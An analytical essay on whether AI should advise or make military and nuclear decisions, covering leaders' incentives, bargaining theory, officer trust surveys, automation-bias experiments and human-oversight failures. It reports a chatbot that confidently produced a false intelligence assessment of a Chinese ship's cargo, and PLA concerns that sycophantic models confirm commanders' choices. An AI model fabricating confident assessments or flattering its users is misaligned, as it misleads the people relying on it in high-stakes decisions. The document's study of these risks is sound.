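*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no leader will hand nuclear decisions to a machine, because politicians are confident in their own judgment. It says American presidents would not let AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear launch. Even proposing it could end a career. In a poll the essay cites, only 3 per cent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. That poll was not about weapons, but the public would probably not trust AI more with a nuclear launch than with information.

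Politicians sometimes give away power, especially when using it would make them unpopular. Many governments let independent central banks set interest rates. Between 1988 and 2005, Congress repeatedly had an independent commission draw up a list of military bases to close, because few members were willing to vote for closing a base in their own district. A prime minister might likewise welcome a machine that told her to give up the reef. But politicians who delegate these decisions can usually change the arrangement later. A leader who let a machine decide on war would risk far more, possibly the destruction of the country, and might have no chance to take the power back.

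The known cases of nuclear delegation mostly fit this explanation. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders and the Soviet Perimeter system provided for an attack that killed the leaders or cut them off. The leaders would by then have lost the power to decide, so they gave up little by authorising others to act.

An elected leader mainly fears voters and rivals in parliament, who would object if a machine made the choice between war and peace. An autocrat often has more to fear from officers, who can disobey orders or carry out a coup. A machine that obeys the autocrat could make those officers less necessary, so an autocrat has a reason to move other decisions from commanders to software while keeping that choice.

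China is the most important case. Xi Jinping commands its armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs them. Under the "Chairman Responsibility System", only he can order the use of nuclear weapons, according to an essay in AI Frontiers. The essay also notes that none of the 9,000 AI-related requests in Probasco and colleagues' study of the People's Liberation Army concerned nuclear decisions. The lack of such requests is weak evidence, because an army that wanted AI for nuclear decisions would probably not advertise for it.

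PLA newspapers and journals disagree about how much commanders should hand over. According to The Star, the *PLA Daily* article of New Year's Eve 2024 gave AI's lack of self-awareness and the need for human judgment to ensure accountability as reasons why it cannot replace commanders. Another article in the newspaper, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with its user. A model could distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm what a commander had already chosen, it argued. But in August 2026, a Ukrainian report, *Chinese military confirms the leading role of artificial intelligence in future wars* (Sizov, 2026), described a journal article by the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. He wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Another article in the same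 journal, which scholars from his university helped write, proposed using algorithms to help commanders work out their plans.

Officers have an interest in saying that machines can't replace officers, so the *PLA Daily* articles are better evidence of what officers want than of what Xi will do. Xi has removed many of his most senior commanders. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, who had been a vice-chairman of the commission. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that the newspaper's promise of human command may no longer hold. CSBA, a Washington research centre, reports that Chinese theorists also expect collaboration between people and machines to greatly improve the PLA's centralised decision-making.

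The closest thing China has shown to a machine in overall command is a research program that plays the top commander in simulated campaigns. According to CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, its designers built it because too few senior commanders were available to take part in large numbers of simulations. It can give orders without human interference, but only in the laboratory.

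A ruler who distrusts officers would still have to trust the engineers who build the software and the people who supply its data. A few engineers may be easier to watch than thousands of officers, but the data problem is harder to solve, because frightened subordinates could mislead a ruler through a machine as easily as in person. If the KGB's officers in London had been supplying data to a modern model, it would have received the same false signs of attack that they sent to Moscow.

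### Making and keeping a bargain

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told him that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept this out of the public settlement. Only a handful of the president's advisers knew about the offer. A machine managing the crisis from official plans and intelligence reports would have had no information about the offer, and might have treated the concession as a mistake.

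Political scientists often explain war as a failure to reach such a deal. Lindsay sets out the simplest version of this "bargaining model". Suppose the reef and its waters are worth 100 to each side and can be divided. The prime minister has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 15. Fighting would give her 45 on average (60 minus 15) and her rival 25. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave her between 45 and 75.

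War can happen if two sides disagree about who would win. If a leader thinks her chance of winning is 80 per cent, she might accept no less than 65 per cent of what is in dispute, after allowing for the costs of war. If her rival thinks her chance is only 40 per cent, he will offer her no more than 55 per cent, so they cannot reach a deal. Machines could help, because two governments with good forecasts should disagree less about a war's likely outcome, and software could search for compromises that tired officials had missed. Leaders are not naturally good at this work. Jervis found that they tend to see a rival's defensive moves as hostile.

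But the forecasts would depend on secrets neither side wants to share, such as where its submarines are. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. AI may even make a bargain harder to find. Lindsay points out that if machines replace soldiers and both sides lose less by fighting, there are fewer deals that both would prefer to war. In the example with the 60 per cent chance, cutting each side's war losses from 15 to 5 would shrink the range of acceptable divisions from 45–75 to 55–65.

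Leaders also use risk to show how much they care. A government that risks sailors' lives by sending them into disputed waters makes its threats more believable. Automated forces have "no skin in the game", as Lindsay puts it, so a rival can't tell whether a government sent drones because they were effective or because it was afraid of casualties. A concession proposed by a machine would raise the same problem, because the rival would want to know whether the prime minister was willing to defend it in parliament, and only she could show that.

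Erskine and Miller add that governments judge one another on the assumption that people are deciding. Each government expects a rival to be afraid, to hold back, and to recognise a gesture meant to calm things down. Those expectations may be wrong if software makes the choices or people simply accept its recommendations. Machines could learn diplomatic signals, and probably will. But leaders whose defences fire automatically can't credibly promise to hold fire unless they can switch those defences off.

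### Johnson's "AI commander"

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, makes a broader case against automating command. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, he argues that if armed forces automate their decision-making, AI will become a strategic actor in war, by choice or by accident, which he calls the "AI commander" problem. He also fears that building ethical rules into machines would spread moral responsibility for war so thinly that nobody clearly held it.

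Johnson illustrates the problem with an invented war over Taiwan in 2027. A swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers, and underwater drones warn it about an American aircraft carrier. Running low on battery, the swarm decides on its own to attack and disables the carrier. The Pentagon orders a bomber to strike a naval base on the island of Hainan, which houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. An AI co-pilot chooses how to attack, using a list of targets that people have approved. China takes the raid as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. It strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. Each side believes its own moves are limited and the other should see them that way.

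The story shows how a machine with authority over a small decision can push leaders towards a large one. However, it is fiction, and a machine makes only the first escalation. People order the raid on Hainan and the nuclear explosion. A reader could conclude that human leaders were the greater danger once the carrier had been hit. The scenario is better evidence against letting drones attack warships without permission than against using AI to advise a president.

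Johnson's longer article, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), argues that machines are unsuited to command because they learn from past data, whereas an enemy in war tries to change the rules. People can make sense of an unfamiliar situation by using experience and intuition to look for the best explanation. Johnson also doubts that a machine can encode the empathy and mercy needed to decide when to seek peace or de-escalate.

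He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement human commanders, let alone replace them. The claim that it cannot reliably complement them was a strong one in 2022 and looks wrong now. Machines have since roughly matched professional forecasters and outperformed human staffs in some of the Air Force's planning tests. These results show that a machine can be useful to the person deciding when to sue for peace, though not that it should make the decision itself.

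His point about the boundary between tactics and strategy has held up better. Johnson argues that limiting automation to small tactical decisions, such as how a drone responds to a nearby ship, would do little to contain the danger, because tactical decisions can have strategic effects. At the reef, an automatic shot that hit a crewed aircraft could leave the prime minister with a much worse crisis. Johnson recommends more testing, human approval of critical strategic decisions, strict rules on when a machine may act, and fail-safes. These recommendations are sensible but not very specific, and human approval helps only if the person has time to think.

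### What officers say they would accept

Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, tested which features of military AI make officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals. He received nearly 100 usable responses from officers he was able to reach, so they don't represent the American military as a whole.

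He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge a series of invented products and several features change at random each time. Comparing the answers shows how much each feature matters on average. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces were using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied in where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), what it was for, how precise it was, how much people controlled it, how many civilians died, how many American soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had it. Officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, giving Lushenko more than 800 ratings, which he converted to run from 0 for strong distrust to 1 for strong trust.

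| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Fewest civilian deaths to most | −0.31 |
| Moderate precision to maximum | +0.11 |
| Some human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Used for strikes to used for gathering intelligence | +0.07 |
| Medium help to the mission to high | +0.05 |
| Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Which other country had it | No clear effect |

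Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did. Officers still gave fully autonomous systems an average trust score of 0.59, slightly above the midpoint, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement didn't always increase their trust. Their comments were sometimes firmer than their ratings. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

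Competition with a faster rival may persuade governments to buy such systems, but in this survey it did not make officers trust them more. Officers trusted a technology about equally whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, including decisions in a crisis. But the officers rated a technology used in battle, after a war had begun, based on attributes such as its precision and the number of soldiers it saved. None had to say whether a president should follow a model's advice to bomb a coastal battery. Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over to strategic decisions, because senior officers connect battlefield operations to strategy. He suggests that researchers who doubt this test scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce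 the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

Officers' trust in a system can differ from their willingness to use it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve technology they do not trust. An officer might approve it because a superior expects it or because the alternative is worse. The reverse can also happen. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study in which Israeli military personnel often resisted an algorithm's targeting advice.

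Attitudes may also change as younger people take command. When Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American officer cadets in November 2023, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Some of this difference may come from inexperience, and the cadets will have more experience by the time any of them advises a president.

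### Which reasons would outlast better machines

Better machines would weaken any case for human control that rests on machine error. Much of Johnson's objection would no longer apply if models gave more consistent advice however a prompt was worded, or coped better with unfamiliar situations. Lushenko's figures suggest that greater precision might also make officers more willing to trust autonomous systems. If the effects add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise one with some human control, because the gain from precision (0.11) slightly exceeds the loss from full autonomy (0.09). The balance would probably be less favorable for strikes, where officers disliked full autonomy more.

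Two technical objections may last longer. AI Frontiers points out that no data exist on fighting a nuclear war, and that governments would need systems an enemy could not manipulate with false inputs. A better model may be no safer against manipulation if the enemy's methods of deception improve just as quickly.

The other reasons don't depend on how accurate the machine is. A perfect forecaster would still not have the right to decide what a country should fight for, and an autocrat would be as unwilling to give up supreme power to a brilliant machine as to a brilliant general. Only someone with the authority to keep a promise can make one to a rival government. In philosophy, *A Theory of Leadership and Its Applications* (Schwab, 2023) similarly argues that fallible human leaders remain necessary however sophisticated or accurate an automated system becomes.

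These reasons could still weaken if laws or public expectations changed. Voters today would probably be horrified to learn that a machine had decided to go to war. After 20 years of reliable advice from machines, they might be angrier with a prime minister who ignored the machine and was wrong than with one who let it decide. She would still have the right to refuse its recommendation, but she would be expected to explain why she refused.

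## If a person still approves, who is deciding?

A prime minister who has the right to refuse a machine's recommendation has formal authority over the decision. Whether she also has effective control depends largely on what she knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The model is about human subordinates, but much of it also applies to software.

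### The uninformed superior

In the model, a superior can choose one of several options or do nothing. A subordinate investigates the options and recommends one. The superior can investigate too, but that takes time and effort. If she finds out how good the options are, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves his recommendation, because an option picked blindly could be disastrous and his favourite is usually good for her as well. In that case he determines the outcome, even though she could overrule him.

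Her average benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

*E* is the chance that she informs herself, *e* is the chance that the subordinate does, *B* is the value of her best option, and *α* is the average share of *B* that she gets from his favourite. Suppose *E* is 10 per cent, *e* is 90 per cent and *α* is 0.8. In 100 decisions, she would choose for herself in 10 and approve a recommendation in 81. In the other 9, neither of them would know anything and nothing would happen. Her total benefit would be about 75*B*, compared with 10*B* if she refused everything she hadn't investigated. Approving without checking is therefore a sensible use of her time, and urging leaders to be more diligent won't do much to change the practice.

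Better advice also gives her less reason to check. Informing herself is worth (1 − *eα*)*B* to her on average, which is 28 per cent of *B* in this example. If *e* rose to 99 per cent and *α* to 0.95, it would be worth only 6 per cent of *B*. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also shift control to the subordinate, because they make it harder for the superior to investigate.

The model assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, because a disastrous choice would hurt him too. That may not hold for a language model, which suffers no such harm and may make a confident recommendation anyway. In the example, the prime minister would then approve invented plans in the 9 decisions where nobody knows anything. She would be better off refusing everything she hadn't checked if each of those plans did more than about seven times as much harm as her best option would do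 good, and an unnecessary war would easily do that much.

At 05:30 she has one assessment and three possible strikes. Aghion and Tirole describe how even an uninformed superior can use her authority. If one option would harm her and the subordinate can prove which, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. She might, for example, reject all three strikes until somebody shows her whether the nearest airfield also houses the rival's nuclear bombers. This works only with evidence she can verify, such as a photograph her own officers can examine. She can't verify the software's 70 per cent estimate of a second launch that way. The tactic also can't add an option nobody listed, so it doesn't fix the main weakness of letting machines list the options and people choose.

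Starting early also helps. Aghion and Tirole point out that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. A prime minister who asks her first question at 05:30 is in a similar position. If her own advisers had started when the track appeared at 03:40, they would have had nearly two hours to form a view before the briefing.

### The Chinese ship

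In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports and circulated it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that officers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked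 at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the boarding.

All of this rests on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One person said the AI-generated report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Many other outlets have carried the story, but they repeat CNN's account without confirming it.

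If the account is right, it supports human review, because people caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. A system authorized to send the boarding party once a report met its conditions would have sent it. But the case also counts against human review, because people had already missed the error more than once. The analyst, who was closest to the manifest, accepted the chatbot's answer, and commanders then launched aircraft because of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analyst and the commanders were uninformed superiors, each approving a recommendation from below. The first recommendation came from a chatbot that should have responded that it didn't know.

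The credit the reviewers deserve depends on how they found the mistake, which is not public (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). If the rules required someone to trace the evidence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though alarmingly late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. One of CNN's sources said such inventions were not isolated in the intelligence agencies, but there is no public count of how many get past review.

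Agencies made mistakes like this before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The dispute caused lasting anger in China but no fighting, so a boarding in 2026 might not have led to war either. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief their colleagues on the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

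### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied when people rely too much on a machine (automation bias) and when they wrongly reject its advice (algorithm aversion). They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

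People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make officers' judgement worse by giving them confidence in the software without teaching them its faults.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed.

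| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

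The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate how often people follow a machine that is wrong, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are better measures. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably much less alarming than they look. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. With five easier rounds per cadet and AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, there should be about 520 rounds with advice, and the table lists 516. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the AI's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The study is decent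 evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but it doesn't show that they reject good advice nearly half the time.

The study also doesn't show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were already better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about AI. That is true, but deciding whether to believe an AI might. The study also didn't test errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In earlier experiments described by Horowitz and colleagues, people in flight simulators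 made such errors even with a very reliable aid.

The encouraging results come from rounds in which people could check the answer themselves, and for a leader that is the most important limitation. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of bias because one of the three features was completely hidden. A prime minister who can't see where a 70 per cent estimate came from is more like the people in those harder rounds. Her advisers' expertise may not protect them either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments, including some in healthcare, in which AI made people perform slightly better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. Experts often failed to recognise its mistakes and recover from them.

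### Patriot in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had the final say on whether to fire. The system wrongly identified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew accepted the identification. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot force.

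The crews also had to pick out a few missiles among thousands of flights. In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries could have expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles alongside at most nine real ones, so no more than 18 per cent of its missile reports would have been right. The crew that shot down the Tornado also could not easily ask anyone else what they saw, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

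The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they misreported data that Aegis had recorded correctly about the airliner. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and a fixation on the expected attack might have led them to distort the data without realising it.

Telling officers to trust AI more, or less, is not much use as general advice. A rule that crews should trust the machine might have saved the airliner in 1988 but not the Tornado in 2003, and a rule that they should trust their own judgement would have had the opposite effect. In both cases, the crew expected an attack and accepted whatever fitted that expectation, which was a colleague's mistaken report in 1988 and the machine's output in 2003.

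The armed services can make either error more likely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, procedures and training can build in automation bias. Drawing on 35 years of working with Patriot crews for the Army, Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

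### Does machine speed make human control an illusion?

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further than Hawley. In their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, online by December 2024, they argue that people approving decisions at machine speed can at best maintain "an illusion of human control". The title refers to an episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

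They argue that more sensors and autonomous weapons produce more decisions than people can handle, so a queue builds up. Officers improvise to clear it. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission, for example by raising the number of decisions it can make alone. All these shortcuts move control to the machine, while the official description still has a human in the loop.

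Hill and Gerras's main example is Israel's Lavender system. One officer who used it said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues question how typical his experience was. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the confidence threshold commanders chose explains more. If so, people had more control over Lavender than the officer's remark suggests, but commanders exercised it by setting the threshold before any name reached him.

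An approval can lose its meaning even when the person giving it isn't rushed. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with an unexplained error message and a prompt to press P to proceed. The errors rarely mattered, so operators got used to pressing the key, sometimes dozens of times a day or more. One operator restarted the machine several times during a real fault and gave a patient repeated overdoses. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations may also start approving them out of habit.

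The West Point study is evidence that haste alone does not make human control unreal. Cadets had only seconds to look at each aircraft, yet they resisted more than 90 per cent of the wrong advice. But they could check the picture, and they judged only ten aircraft, with no others waiting. Nobody has published a comparable test of officers facing hundreds of recommendations in a row, the situation Hill and Gerras describe.

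The *Vincennes* is an awkward case for them too. Its crew had real control and used it badly. They did not defer to their highly automated system, even though they were under great pressure.

The claim is convincing for long queues of quick decisions that nobody can check. It is much less convincing for the prime minister, whose six hours are enough to have an assessment questioned if she has someone to do it. But when she approves a strike on the battery, she also approves a route, a choice of weapon and an estimate of civilian deaths. Leaders have always approved such bundles and relied on officers to examine the parts. If those officers were clearing a queue by accepting whatever the software recommended, she would be approving parts that nobody had examined.

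Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* responds to the same problem by proposing that operators stop approving each target and instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in what it attacks. People would exercise the rest of their control beforehand, through the system's design. That suits air defence, where operators can compare many similar engagements. It would not help with the decision to bomb the battery, because a government makes that decision once and has no pattern to watch.

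### Better evidence for the person approving

Independent sources have the best record of any remedy. In 1979 and 1980, American officers dismissed false nuclear alarms by contacting the satellite and radar stations directly. The Patriot battery without its communications equipment shows what can happen when a crew can't make such a check. But sources are independent only if different people or systems interpret them. The chatbot in the ship case drew on public information and intercepted signals, which a reader might have taken as corroboration, but its whole conclusion rested on one misreading. To catch it, someone would have had to read the manifest without the chatbot's help.

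Verifying intelligence takes skilled people, who may be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

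Labelling reports that AI helped to write would be easier. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the false report on the ship looked like any other. Its readers therefore had no particular reason to ask how the analyst had produced it. No published test shows whether a label would help, and the West Point results suggest that a bare "made with AI" label might not. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The label would also stop setting reports apart if analysts came to use AI for nearly all of them. Stating which claims a person had checked against the original evidence would be more useful.

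Such a label would need a shared meaning, and there is currently none. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the American government use different tools under different safety standards and have no single standard for verifying the tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public. This is promising because it suggests that trained officers will use information about uncertainty if they have it. It did not help the cadets in the experiment, because Kahn and Horowitz had made the advice right or wrong at random, however the adviser was described. Petrov's computer reported its own reliability as high, and a confident label like that on a bad system would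 mislead the officers who pay attention to labels.

Uncertainty figures are therefore useful only if somebody has compared past figures with what happened. An agency could check whether the claims its software rated at 70 per cent turned out to be true about 70 per cent of the time. It could do this for claims about what a ship is carrying, which inspectors can eventually verify, but hardly for estimates of the chance that a particular government will start a war.

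Explanations from the software are not a reliable substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs got users to question the output and check it independently. At the reef, the staff might have to write down their own estimate of the chance of a second launch before the screen showed them the 70 per cent.

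### Training, dissent and a second signature

The case for training rests mostly on the cadets and on Patriot. After 2003 the Army made crews practise situations like the ones that had led to the shootdowns. CSET concludes that such efforts can succeed but that accidents remain possible. Training would ideally include many cases in which the machine is wrong, so that officers get practice at rejecting bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

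Youth alone probably does not protect analysts from trusting AI too much. Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts in particular were likely to trust AI tools without enough questioning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. This does not necessarily contradict the West Point results, because the cadets did better than civilians of the same age, and nobody has compared them with older officers. The sources also said AI had put pressure on analysts to publish faster, so a cadet who checks carefully in an experiment may check less after a few years under that pressure.

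A different weakness arises when every report comes from one assessment, because staff may never consider that the assessment could be wrong. One remedy is an analyst whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. There seem to be no published tests of this remedy with AI advice, and the historical evidence is mixed. Kennedy got better advice in 1962 after encouraging his advisers to disagree. Israel set up a unit of official dissenters in its military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had one when Hamas surprised it in October 2023. A dissenter needs access to the original evidence and a leader who will listen, and finding such a leader is harder than providing the evidence.

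The person who has doubts also needs the authority to act on them. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigation. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer, who could not stop the firing himself or herself, noticed that the supposed missile had become a blue track, which marks a friendly aircraft. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might have fired on its own side, but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire.

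Requiring a second person to approve would help most if that person judged separately from the first. If one cadet has an 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice, two who judged separately would both follow it about 0.7 per cent of the time. But if the second approver looks at the same screen and sees the first one's signature, that chance may stay close to 8.3 per cent.

A second approver may even make the first one careless. In Aghion and Tirole's model, dividing authority among several superiors weakens oversight, because each gains less from investigating and all of them may have to agree before they can intervene. Letting any one of them halt the action removes the need for agreement, but each may still leave the checking to the others. To get close to the 0.7 per cent, a government would need to give the second approver different sources and have both people record their answers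 before comparing them. The *Gettysburg* case suggests that the second approver should also be able to stop an attack already under way.

### Officers who can refuse

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that the freedom of officers and soldiers to resist orders is a safeguard against bad ones. Armed forces demand obedience, but a unit can question an order that doesn't fit what it sees, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A single hack, mistake or illegal command at the top therefore doesn't automatically spread through the whole force.

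Torges warns that automation removes this safeguard one layer at a time. A pilot already directs several drones in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated to carry out an order. If software later directs groups of drones, and other software directs that software, one person could command a force that carries out every order. Anyone who deceived or replaced that person, or hacked their systems, would control the whole force. On this view, keeping a human at the top is not enough, and a government should count how many people would have to cooperate to carry out a large attack.

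Torges looks to nuclear command for remedies. Codes and secure communications ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. Dividing the force limits how much damage one compromised commander or computer can do. Other rules guard against a genuine order that is wrong, by requiring more than one party to agree or by letting those further down the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects armed forces to adopt the first two remedies fairly willingly, because they protect the commander's control. He expects resistance to the rules on agreement and refusal, because they limit the commander, who usually has to consent to them.

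The argument is persuasive about coups and reckless orders, but less so about false information. An officer ordered to board a Chinese ship that was supposedly carrying parts for nuclear weapons would have had no obvious reason to refuse. The order might well have been lawful if the report had been true, and the boarding party could have learned that it was false only by opening the cargo. Subordinates can correct such an error if they have evidence that the leader lacks. A pilot, for example, might see families at a target listed as a barracks. A drone's camera might record the same families, but the drone would call off the attack only if someone had designed it to do so.

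Giving more people the power to refuse can also backfire, because a leader who doubts that officers will obey has a reason to bypass them. Perimeter's rockets could do this by sending a launch order straight to the silos. A government that wants to keep refusal as a safeguard therefore has to limit the grounds for it, so that its own leaders and its enemies still believe that officers will carry out a lawful order.
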